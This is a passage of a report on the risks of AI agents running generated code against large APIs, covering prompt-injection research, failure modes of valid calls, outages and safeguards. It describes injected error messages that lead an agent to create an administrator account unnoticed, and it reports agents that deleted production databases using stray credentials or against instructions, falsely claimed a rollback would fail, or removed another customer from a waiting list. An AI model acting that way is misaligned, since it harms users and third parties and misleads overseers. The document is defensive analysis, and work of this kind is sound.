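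The two studies tested different things, which may explain why this result is so far from the 94.8% in *CARI*. Much of the text on GitHub was in comments that are invisible on the page, and removing those comments stopped the small model from complying at all. *CARI* used text written to fit the task and delivered it as an error when the agent needed help. The GitHub study also took only one response from each model for each attack, while a real attacker can keep trying. A current model will probably ignore crude instructions in a firewall log, but there is much less reason to expect it to ignore instructions in a plausible error message.

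### Fewer chances to inject, but more calls when it works

Code mode can keep much hostile text away from the model. For example, a program can return only a count from the firewall log. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that injected text persists in an agent's working memory and can affect later decisions, so keeping it out benefits later turns too.

However, keeping results out of the context protects the agent less than their number suggests. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed the same kind of attack at different points in a series of direct calls by GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at the first result, 4 of 20 at the second and 2 of 20 at the third. If other models behave similarly, the earliest outside text is the most dangerous, and in code mode that text may be the output of the first program.

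The format of a tool's output may also matter. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when tools returned free-form text than when they returned JSON or a similar structured format. APIs mostly return JSON, but a program can easily turn it into an ordinary sentence before the model reads it, which would remove any protection the structure gave.

Code mode can make a successful attack worse. Suppose the company has 30 domains and the model accepts a false instruction to switch off their firewalls. An agent that makes one direct call per turn needs 30 turns, and at each turn the client could ask for approval or the model could notice that something is wrong. A program can switch off all 30 firewalls in one loop. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of agents. Its basic version treats an obeyed instruction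 as a single call, and its general version treats it as a program, which can read more data and start further injected programs.

The user may also see nothing unusual. In the demonstration with the error message, the rewritten program created the administrator account and then ran the query the user had asked for. The client's log would show the whole program as one call, so the two extra operations would be easy to miss.

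No experiment has measured how these effects balance, and the answer probably differs between tasks. An agent that counts blocked requests doesn't need to read anything outsiders wrote, so code mode can remove the danger almost completely. An agent that answers customers' messages has to read them with or without code mode, so code mode keeps out little of the hostile text, and a fooled agent can still make many calls in a single program.

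## How can permitted calls combine into a failure that nobody intended?

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. Even if the company has authorised every call and the API accepts every argument, the calls can cause harm because of their order, their number or the data they act on. Software has failed in this way for decades, so the best-documented cases come from ordinary automation. With code mode, a model writes new automation for each task and runs it immediately.

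### Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026

Some of Cloudflare's customers bring their own blocks of IP addresses, called prefixes. Cloudflare announces these prefixes to other networks so that they send it the traffic for those addresses. If it withdraws a prefix, other networks can't find a route and the customer's services become unreachable. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 prefixes by mistake, a quarter of the 4,306 it was announcing for these customers.

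*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) attributes the outage to a new clean-up task. The task was supposed to query an internal API for prefixes awaiting deletion and then delete them. Its request ended in `?pending_delete`, with no value. The API returned only the prefixes awaiting deletion if `pending_delete` had a value, and every customer's prefixes if it didn't, so the task began deleting them all. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) infers from the published code that the API expected `pending_delete=true`.

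Tuber and Trumic describe an ordinary scheduled program and do not mention an AI agent running it or writing its code. Cloudflare announced the code mode server for its whole API on the same day, but they do not connect the two.

The task still resembles many programs that agents write in code mode, because it fetched a list and began acting on the items before anyone had looked at them. It started at 17:56 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers began responding at 18:13, and one of them stopped it at 18:46. At about 22 prefixes a minute, it would have needed almost two and a half more hours to delete the rest. A program that took a tenth of a second per deletion would have deleted 1,100 prefixes in less than two minutes, before the engineers could respond.

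Human review hadn't caught the mistake. The code had been in Cloudflare's code base for 15 days. Engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what happened when the task changed customers' data on its own. Hochstein points out that Cloudflare built the task to replace a risky manual job, and that clean-up is always dangerous because people are rarely certain that something is no longer in use.

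### How valid calls go wrong

#### Missing values and shortened lists

Suppose a company asks its agent to shut down servers that receive no traffic. The monitoring service has no traffic count for servers whose monitoring is switched off. If the agent's program replaces a missing count with zero, it shuts those servers down too, however busy they are.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) uses the term "unsignalled failure" for a response whose status indicates success but whose content is empty, corrupted or cut short. The program has no error to handle. A model that has never seen a response from the service also has to guess what a missing value means, just as it may have to guess field names when the stubs don't describe return values. *ProgAgent* (2026) therefore instructs its model to print and inspect the first result before processing many items.

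A shortened list can do similar damage. Dunkel's format lets library authors limit how many items or pages a tool returns, which saves tokens. If a program compares all of a company's servers with only the first 100 entries of an inventory, every server further down the inventory looks unknown. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) observes that partial results, unlike explicit errors, remain available for later reasoning. The API, the software around it and the program can each work as designed, so the fault may not lie in any one of them.

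#### One mistake, hundreds of times

A company asks its agent to set 300 websites to cache pages for five minutes. The program sets the value to 5, but the API measures in seconds. Five seconds is a valid setting, so the API accepts all 300 requests. The cached pages now expire almost immediately, and the company's servers soon receive far more traffic.

People can make the same kind of mistake with a single command. In 2017, an authorised employee of Amazon's cloud business followed an established procedure to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. In code mode, the model chooses such inputs, and a loop applies them to every item on the list.

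#### Stopping halfway

Suppose a program replaces an old firewall rule on 200 websites. For each site, it deletes the old rule and then creates the new one. If it stops between those two calls, some sites have the new rule, some still have the old one, and one site has neither.

A program can stop because a call fails or it runs out of time. Dunkel's software ends a program after a set time, 30 seconds by default, and restricts the number of API calls. These limits prevent runaway loops, but they don't reverse the calls the program has already made.

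Failures become likely in long programs even when each call is reliable. If each call has a 0.5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 200 calls is:

```
1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63%
```

Two hundred calls is high but realistic. In *I-PTC*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks such as scheduling meetings and comparing delivery costs. The 100 main tasks take an average of 87.7 API calls each, and about a tenth take 202 or more.

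| Calls in the program | Chance of at least one failure | Chance if the program retries each failed call once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 0.08% |
| 88 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 63% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 87% | 1% |

Real failures often come in clusters. An overloaded API may reject dozens of requests in a row and then work without errors for hours. More programs would therefore finish without a failure than the second column shows, and an immediate retry would help less than the third column shows.

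The chance of a failure is the same for 200 direct calls. But with direct calling, the model can receive the error from a failed call before it makes the next one. In code mode, an unhandled error ends the program. If the program catches an error and ignores it, one item is left undone and the failure isn't reported to the model.

#### Retries that repeat an action

Retrying an action is safe only if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a particular DNS record is safe to retry, because the second request finds nothing to delete. But if a program asks an API to delete "the oldest backup" and the reply gets lost after the deletion, retrying deletes the next-oldest backup too.

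Either the runtime or the agent can repeat a call. In Dunkel's system, the runtime can retry a request after certain errors, with increasing delays, so the program may have no record that the request was sent twice. When a program fails, the agent that Felendler and colleagues studied writes and runs a revised version, which may repeat calls that had already succeeded.

Starting each program in an empty sandbox makes repeated calls more likely. Mao and colleagues compared ordinary code mode with a version that keeps variables from one program to the next. To answer a follow-up question, GPT-5.4 made 30.6 API calls when each program started afresh and 8.0 when it could reuse earlier data. Fetching data again mainly wastes time, but repeating the earlier program's calls can be harmful if any of them created or deleted something.

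Agents also repeat themselves when they call tools directly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into simulated tools that six models called directly. After a timeout, the agent called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of trials. It made an identical call at least three times in a row in only 1.1%, so most of the repetition involved different arguments. Kraishan didn't measure repetition in trials without faults, so some of those calls may have been ordinary work.

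#### Lists that are out of date

An agent writes a program that lists the IP addresses no website uses and then releases them. If a colleague assigns one of those addresses to a new website between the two steps, the program takes the new site offline, even though the list was correct when the program fetched it.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a much larger failure of this kind in October 2025. Many other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. One program regularly produced plans that listed the servers behind DynamoDB's DNS name, and several copies of another program applied those plans. Each copy checked once, before applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the one in use.

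One copy passed this check and then ran into long delays. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main DNS name for the region, another copy had already applied a newer plan there. The slow copy replaced the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted plans that were many generations old, including the one now in use, which removed every IP address from the DNS record. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to fix it. AWS describes a fault in conventional automation and mentions no AI agent.

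Code mode can reduce this risk. A program that fetches a list and acts on it within seconds leaves less time for the list to change than an agent that makes 30 direct calls, one per turn. But waiting for approval increases the risk. In Cloudflare's experimental runtime, a program that resumes after approval receives the recorded results of its earlier calls. If the user takes an hour to approve a deletion, the program is working from a list at least an hour old. Mao and colleagues also warn about out-of-date variables in their version of code mode, which keeps data between programs.

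#### Settings that depend on each other

Many settings depend on a setting in another product to work as intended. Suppose a website's DNS record sends visitors through Cloudflare, which filters the traffic and shows browsers a valid certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. To investigate a slow page, an agent changes the record so that visitors connect directly to the company's server.

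The firewall rules are unchanged, but the traffic no longer passes through them. If only Cloudflare trusts the server's own certificate, visitors also see a security warning. An agent that checked the firewall and the certificate separately would find both as the company had configured them.

Such dependencies also make mistakes harder to undo. In the February outage, the clean-up task deleted some of the settings that connected prefixes to Cloudflare's products. Customers who had lost only the announcement could restore it themselves, and about 800 prefixes were back by around 20:20 UTC. Roughly 300 others had lost their connecting settings, which engineers finished restoring across Cloudflare's network at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours 7 minutes, although their timeline covers an hour less.

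Amazon's failure also spread through dependencies. Engineers restored DynamoDB's DNS information in about two and a half hours, but the system that manages Amazon's rental servers relied on DynamoDB to keep track of its machines. Once DynamoDB returned, that system had so many machines to register again that it stopped making progress. Customers couldn't reliably start new servers until the following afternoon, about 14 hours after the first failure.

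### Would the model notice the first odd result?

Under direct calling, a model that changes one website at a time can read the first response and stop before changing the second. It might see "5 seconds" in the response and correct the cache setting. In code mode, the model sees no results until the program ends. The program can stop early only under conditions that the model wrote into the code.

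How much protection this removes depends on how often models notice that something is wrong. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks in simulated file systems, travel services and similar environments. In the trials that Kraishan analysed, agents recognised 91.3% of explicit errors as problems. They recognised only 58.8% of plausible but wrong values, such as a changed number or a list with one item missing. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked.

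Direct calling therefore lets the model notice an odd result, but often it doesn't. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. Kraishan tested fairly small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so current leading models may notice more. Many agents also request several direct calls in one turn, which prevents the model from reading the first result before it requests the second.

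Code partly makes up for the loss. A program can check every response for a missing count, and it will check item 200 the same way it checked item 1. It also passes identifiers between calls in variables, whereas a model making 200 direct deletions has to write out 200 identifiers and could get one wrong.

These advantages probably contribute to the large differences that Mao and colleagues found. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.8% of their tasks with direct calling and 84.2% with ordinary code mode, and GPT-5.4 rose from 18.6% to 71.5%. They designed the tasks to need many calls and a lot of computation, which suits code. They measured how often the agents succeeded, but not how much damage the failures would have done on a real service.

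Exact copying inside a program doesn't help if the program changes before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from real use of Claude Code. Among the calls that contained code, special character sequences or long text, the software between the model and the shell altered 12.0%. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. In many search patterns, `\.` matches only a dot, while `.` matches any character, so a lost backslash could make a deletion apply to more names than the model intended. These figures are for shell commands and don't show how often this happens with Cloudflare's `execute()`.

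### A hypothetical case: deleting unused DNS records

Suppose a company has 400 DNS records, each for a different name, and tells its agent to "delete the DNS records we no longer use". The records themselves don't show whether anyone uses them, so the model has to choose a rule. It finds an endpoint that counts how often computers looked up each name in the past 30 days, and decides that a record with no lookups is unused. With invented function names, it writes:

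```
const records = await listRecords({ domain: "example.com" });
const lookups = await countLookups({ domain: "example.com", days: 30 });
let deleted = 0;
for (const r of records) {
  const count = lookups[r.name] ?? 0;
  if (count === 0) {
    await deleteRecord({ id: r.id });
    deleted++;
  }
}
return deleted + " unused records deleted";
```

The expression `?? 0` means "use zero if there is no value". The endpoint returns counts only for the 200 busiest names, so the program treats the other 200 records as unused. Of these, 140 really are unused, but the company needs the other 60, which include the address of a standby website, a payroll page that staff open once a month, and a record that a certificate provider checks before each renewal.

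The program tries to delete all 200 records. The API deletes the 120th but replies too late, and the program stops with an error.

| Stage | What happens to the records | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| First program | It deletes 120 of the 400 | A request timed out |
| Second program, with the same code | It lists the remaining 280 and deletes the 80 without a count | "80 unused records deleted" |
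| Final answer | 200 are gone, including 60 that the company needs | The model tells the user that it deleted 80 |

The final answer is wrong because the first program stopped before returning its count. A careful model would check what that program had done before running it again, but nothing requires this check, and the second program finishes normally.

The company may notice nothing at first, because other computers cache DNS answers for a while and people rarely look up these 60 names. The payroll page fails at the end of the month. The certificate expires some weeks later because the provider can no longer make its check. The standby website is unreachable on the day the main one fails. To repair any of this, the company needs the contents of the deleted records, which the program neither saved nor returned.

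Under direct calling, the model would have read the records and the counts before deleting anything. It might have recognised names such as "standby" and "payroll", or identified the total of exactly 200 counts as suspicious. Once the deletions had begun, reading each response would have helped much less, because deleting a needed record produces the same confirmation as deleting an unused one. Making one deletion per turn would mainly have given the user more time to intervene.

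Code mode also allowed a better program. One extra line at the start of the loop would have stopped it before the first deletion:

```
if (!(r.name in lookups)) throw new Error("No count for " + r.name);
```

This check is exact and takes almost no extra work, but the model has to account for the possibility that a count is missing. The check also doesn't correct the rule for deciding which records are unused. Even with complete statistics, the program would have deleted the standby website's record if the site had gone 30 days without a lookup.

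### Can developers test the combinations in advance?

Cloudflare counts 2,594 tools in the full version of its API. The number of ways to choose two different endpoints is:

```
2,594 × 2,593 ÷ 2 = 3,363,121
```

At one test per second, trying each of these 3.4 million pairs once would take about 39 days. One test per pair isn't enough, because the result can depend on the order of the calls, their arguments and how the account is configured. Programs also combine more than two endpoints. There are about 2.9 billion groups of three, and testing each once at the same rate would take 92 years.

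The number of possible combinations also keeps growing. Carey presents it as an advantage that agents can use new Cloudflare products without new tool definitions, but each new endpoint can be paired with every existing one. Under both direct calling and code mode, the model chooses which calls to combine only after the user makes a request. Dunkel welcomes this because an agent can then answer questions that the library's developers never anticipated, but the developers can't test those combinations in advance.

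Still, far fewer than 3.4 million pairs are dangerous. Two calls that only read data can't normally interfere with each other, and changing a video's title has no effect on a DNS record. If the endpoints were divided evenly among 50 products, only about 66,000 pairs, or 2%, would belong to the same product. Developers could concentrate on those pairs and on known connections between products, such as the one between DNS and certificates, but they would miss any connection they didn't know about.

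Counting pairs can also distract from simpler faults. Cloudflare's clean-up task listed prefixes and then deleted them, an obvious combination to test. A test that sent `pending_delete=true` would have passed. Finding the fault required testing the same two operations with no value for `pending_delete` and with test data that included prefixes the task should have left alone.

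## What happens when agents can change critical infrastructure?

If an agent deletes the wrong DNS records, a shop may lose a day's sales, while a hospital may lose the website where patients read their test results and the email doctors use to refer patients. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that losing them would seriously weaken the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. Critical infrastructure sectors include energy, water, health care, communications and information technology.

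### Networks, office systems and machines

How much harm an agent can do depends on the kind of system it can change.

| System | Examples | How an agent would reach it | Effect of a wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and cloud services | DNS, firewalls, rented servers | Directly, through the provider's API | Websites and applications become unreachable or lose their protection |
| IT systems of hospitals, utilities and governments | Patient records, billing, staff accounts | Through an API, an MCP server or a shell | Staff lose data or access, and services slow down or stop |
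| Equipment that controls physical processes | Pumps, generators, traffic signals | Usually only through a connected business system | Machines can stop, break or injure people |

Code mode suits internet and cloud services best, because customers already configure them through large APIs. Office systems often have APIs too, though usually smaller ones.

Engineers call the equipment in the last row operational technology (OT). *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses a definition from the American standards institute NIST, which describes OT as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment. Examples include industrial control systems, fire control systems and the systems that lock and unlock a building's doors.

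The agencies sort these systems into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Operators typically use small predictive models at levels 0 to 3, for example to detect a failing machine. They typically use language models only on the business networks, sometimes with data exported from the equipment. An agent on a business network might recommend a date for repairing a pump, but it couldn't switch the pump off.

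This separation may not last. The agencies expect manufacturers to sell more devices with built-in AI that can change how equipment is controlled, and they discuss supervisory control systems that run in the cloud. If one of these cloud systems had a web API, a developer could give agents access to it through code mode, as with any other service.

A failure in an office system can also stop a physical service. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major American fuel pipeline after ransomware infected its business network, although the attackers hadn't taken control of the pipeline itself.

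### What one customer's credential can change

Roughly a fifth of all websites used Cloudflare in late 2025, but an agent using a customer's credential for Cloudflare's API has only the access that the customer granted, to specific accounts and with specific permissions.

Within one account, the damage could be severe. Suppose a hospital gives its agent every available permission on its Cloudflare account. The agent could make the patient website unreachable, delete the DNS records that direct incoming email, and switch off the firewall. If the hospital also uses Cloudflare to control who may open its internal applications, a changed access rule could lock out the staff or let strangers in. But the agent couldn't change another hospital's settings, Cloudflare's routers or the software that all its customers share. Those changes require access inside Cloudflare, which the clean-up task behind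 the outage of 20 February 2026 had.

The limit protects the provider's network better than it protects the public. A single account may hold all of a government department's websites, or those of a software company whose product thousands of clinics use. Separate accounts can also fail together if their owners use the same agent. For example, a model that regularly misreads one field in an API's response may write the same faulty program for hundreds of customers.

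Engineers at cloud companies also use agents, and an engineer may have access to systems that many customers share. An agent with that access could do damage that no customer's agent could.

### Live systems that agents have damaged

In three well-known cases, an agent damaged a live system that its permissions allowed it to change.

| Case | Interface | Scope of access | Loss | Recovery | Code mode? |
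|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The coding agent's own tools for running commands | A development environment connected to the live database | Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | The user restored the data with a rollback | No |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon's coding agent; the exact interface is not public | An engineer's role with broader permissions than expected | One service in one region, for 13 hours | Amazon restored the service | None reported |
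| PocketOS, April 2026 | One request to a cloud provider's API, sent from a shell | Every operation in the API | The live database and its attached backups | An old backup first, and later the lost data | No |

These systems were an investor's trial project, a tool for tracking cloud spending, and software for car rental businesses. None was critical infrastructure, but a hospital or utility could give an agent the same kind of access.

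#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes the software that its customers use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system used for testing. The company's founder published an account the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

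1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the cloud provider Railway.
2. It looked for a credential and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this credential to add and remove web domains.
3. It used curl, a command-line program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API a single request to delete the volume.
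4. Railway's API accepted the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the backups on it disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

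Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a production database. The agent used a long-lived credential that it had found on a developer's machine and that covered the whole account. Railway confirms the central facts of the incident as Crane reported them, though Crane isn't a neutral witness, because he blames Railway and Cursor and had already contacted lawyers.

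The length of the outage is less certain. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it lasted 30 hours. But according to Crane, he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. Railway recovered the data after Crane published his account.

Crane also presents the agent's written "confession" as evidence of why it deleted the volume. In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so the confession is much weaker evidence than the recorded request.

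Railway already had a safeguard that could have prevented the loss. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. A Railway employee confirmed this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. By 1 May, Railway had extended the 48-hour period to its API.

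Programs written in code mode work through APIs, so they bypass the warnings and waiting periods on a provider's website unless the provider also builds them into the API. A provider may have added these protections to its website over many years because people make mistakes, while assuming that scripts calling the API had been tested.

#### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the project's live database. It then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

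The loss was therefore smaller than it first appeared, but if a user had believed the agent, they might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, but that instruction did not restrict its access.

The Amazon case is more disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The newspaper's sources said the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025.

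Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, the tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its regions in mainland China. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

The two accounts are compatible, because the agent could have chosen a destructive action and the permissions could have been too broad to stop it. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, but the agent's choice still matters. This is the only one of the three cases in which the agent worked inside a major cloud provider. The incident affected one minor service, but it is closer to a failure of shared infrastructure than anything a customer's agent could cause within the customer's own account.

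#### Agents that went beyond their permission

Narrow credentials help only if the agent stays within them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. This case doesn't show that code mode makes such access more likely.

An agent can also harm people other than its user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, described an incident in August in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. If an agent did the same in a hospital appointment system, the person removed could miss treatment.

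### Would code mode have changed the outcome?

As of October 2026, no publicly known case ties code mode itself to a failure of critical infrastructure. The PocketOS agent came closest, because its model wrote a command that called an API. But it made a single call from an ordinary shell. It didn't write a program to combine several calls or use a sandbox with the credential kept outside.

Cloudflare's version of code mode would have blocked one of the steps, finding a stray credential in a file, because its sandbox has no file system. This protection disappears if the agent also has a shell on the developer's machine, as coding agents usually do.

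If PocketOS had deliberately connected the agent to Railway through a code mode server, using the same broad credential, the agent wouldn't have needed to search for anything. A one-line program could have deleted the volume, with the host adding the credential, and a slightly longer one could have deleted every volume in the account. Direct tool calling would have prevented the loss only if the agent had no tool for deleting volumes, or if a person had refused the call.

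Railway's API has a problem similar to the one with execute(). It uses GraphQL, a query language in which the client names the operation it wants in the text of the request. Requests to read data and requests to delete it can go to the same address with the same HTTP method, so a filter has to read that text to tell them apart.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that code mode is safe. The method is about a year old, and companies don't have to publish the details that would reveal such a case. We know what the PocketOS agent did because the company's founder published the command. Amazon hasn't published an equivalent record for Kiro. Nobody reports how many agents work on live systems without damaging them, so we can't estimate how often such failures happen from a handful of incidents.

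### What official bodies advise

Three official guides cover different parts of the problem. None of them mentions code mode, but each contains advice that applies to it.

| Guide | What it covers | Main advice on access | What it contains on generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational technology, December 2025 | AI connected to physical equipment | Limit AI's active control unless a person is involved | Advice for AI that updates a machine's control logic |
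| Agentic AI, May 2026 | Agents based on language models | Never grant broad or unrestricted access | Code execution as one of the conditions to vary in tests |
| MCP, May 2026 | MCP clients and servers | Deny each server any access it doesn't need | Warnings about outside code that reaches a place where it can run |

#### Physical equipment

The guide to operational technology is the strictest. In it, CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because the models may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information that an operator then acts on.

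The agencies are more open to uses that can't change anything. Their example is a system that predicts industrial generator failures 30 days in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the owner might replace a part too early. That costs money, but the generator keeps running, and the maintenance staff can check the prediction against the machine.

The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice. They want people to intervene at defined points, especially where AI updates control logic, the instructions that run a machine. This is the closest the guide comes to code mode, since in both cases the AI changes the instructions a system carries out. A faulty instruction to a pump, however, can cause a flood before anyone has read the log.

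The agencies also want equipment to fall back on conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. This requires staff who can still run the equipment by hand, and the agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. They recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back into it, so that the AI system doesn't become a route into the equipment.

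An agent that writes maintenance reports from exported data could use code mode and still follow all this advice. An agent that can open a valve through execute() would need human oversight at the points where its program could cause harm. An approval prompt that shows only a long program would be a poor way to provide that oversight.

#### Agents in general

CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom announced broader guidance on agents on 1 May. The guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The August notice about the waiting list gives individuals much the same advice.

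The rule about access is the more important of the two. PocketOS had given its agent a routine task in a test environment, which most people would have considered low-risk. But the credential was dangerous because it permitted far more than the task required.

The agencies illustrate this with a software update agent that can write to almost any file on a company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group tells it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the person asking shouldn't be able to delete them. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its own authority to do something the requester couldn't do directly.

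The guide also warns that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences and turn minor errors into major problems. It recommends that a person approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A developer who follows this advice can't let the model judge whether its own program is dangerous enough to show to the user.

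The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expanding access gradually. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency. This is in some tension with the guide's advice on approval for high-impact actions, since organisations that used agents only for low-risk tasks would rarely need it. But the agencies also observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so much of the advice is probably for organisations that won't wait.

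This ranking matters here because code mode's main attraction is efficiency. A utility that follows the guide could still use code mode to save tokens, but the saving wouldn't justify a broader credential. Anthropic's advice to use code for large services such as Cloudflare and Kubernetes is compatible with the guide only if the saving isn't used to justify broader credentials for those services.

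#### MCP and generated code

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on the protocol through which most code mode servers reach their users. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and the core specification doesn't require credentials to expire. Each server's developers have to add protections that users may assume are already there.

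In one of the agency's examples, a user of GitHub's MCP server could grant access to all their private and public repositories at once. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Both actions were permitted, so the harm came from combining them, which a program in code mode can do in two lines.

The NSA also warns that servers can often gain new capabilities after a user approves them, without needing new approval. Search and execute works this way by design, so permission for a whole product may later cover endpoints that didn't exist when the user granted it.

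The part of the guide most relevant to code mode discusses arbitrary code execution, a class of serious vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code of their choosing on a system. The NSA advises treating every tool execution as potentially high-risk and isolating it with strict limits on permissions and resources. Because code mode runs newly written code on purpose, and hostile text can influence that code, this advice applies even when nothing has gone wrong.

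The agency also advises developers to check the inputs of every tool call against a precise schema and to log the exact parameters. The only parameter of execute() is a program, so developers have to apply both measures to the API requests that the program makes.

Malik and colleagues point out that the NSA has published no equivalent guidance for agents that use a command line, and call this a sign of risk. The PocketOS agent worked this way, sending its request from a shell without using MCP. But the gap in guidance is smaller than they suggest, because the joint guidance on agents covers any interface. Its advice to limit an agent's access to the minimum its task needs would have applied to the credential the agent used to delete the database.

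None of this guidance is binding in itself. CISA and its partners say that following their guide to operational technology is voluntary. A hospital or utility may have legal duties under other rules, but the guides don't require it to limit an agent's credential before connecting the agent to a live system.

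## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what do they cost?

A safeguard can use only the information available when it acts. A company sets a credential's scope before the model writes the program, so the limit has to cover anything the program might do. A check on each API call can use the call's actual arguments, but by then the program may already have changed 40 other settings.

### Before the task

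#### Narrower credentials

A company can limit which operations a credential allows, which resources it covers and how long it lasts, if the provider supports all three. Suppose an agent needs to fix a firewall rule on some of the company's websites. Its credential could allow changes to firewall rules but not to DNS records, cover only the sites in the task, and expire the same evening. The API enforces these limits regardless of what code the model writes.

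The time limit matters because people leave copies of credentials behind. If the credential that the PocketOS agent found had expired an hour after it was created, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the database.

A company can also separate reading from writing. The agent proposes a change using a read-only credential, and the host applies it with a second credential after somebody approves it. Hostile text in a log can then influence the agent's proposal, but it can't change a setting on its own.

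The best evidence for withholding access comes from Rai's small pilot, in which none of the 108 attacks succeeded when a router had left the agent with only a few tools. A narrow credential should help for the same reason, although Rai didn't test one. Such a credential doesn't prevent mistakes within its scope, so an agent allowed to edit rules on 50 sites can still make the same wrong edit on all of them.

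Anthropic offers vaults, which hold a user's credentials and add them to each MCP connection. This saves developers from passing credentials around, but storing a credential in a vault does not narrow the access it grants.

#### A list of endpoints that people can review

In Dunkel's DADL format, each tool has an entry with its method, path, description and access label. An entry for the firewall task could look like this:

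```
update_rule:
  method: PATCH
  path: /sites/{site}/rules/{rule}
  access: write
  description: "Change one firewall rule"
```

Dunkel claims that the format has a property he calls Declarative Closure, meaning that a file's tools can address only a finite set of endpoints, which a reviewer can determine by reading the file. This works because a program can call only the tools in the file, and each tool has a fixed method and path pattern. An ordinary MCP server can't guarantee this in general, because its code may build addresses while it runs.

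The guarantee covers kinds of operation, not which resources they affect. In the entry above, `{site}` and `{rule}` can take any value, so this one endpoint covers every rule on every site. For an API like Railway's, where requests to read and to delete can go to the same address, a reviewer would learn very little from a list of endpoints. DADL files can also include other files, which the reviewer has to read as well.

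Reading the list takes work. Dunkel says the GitHub file is about 2,700 lines long and concedes that nobody can understand it at a glance. But a reviewer who reads it all has covered every endpoint.

#### What the access labels mean

| Label | Meaning in DADL | Example for a firewall |
|---|---|---|
| read | Retrieves data, with no side effects | List a site's rules |
| write | Creates or updates something | Change the address in a rule |
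| admin | Performs a privileged operation | Let another person manage the firewall |
| dangerous | Destroys something or can't be reversed | Delete every rule |

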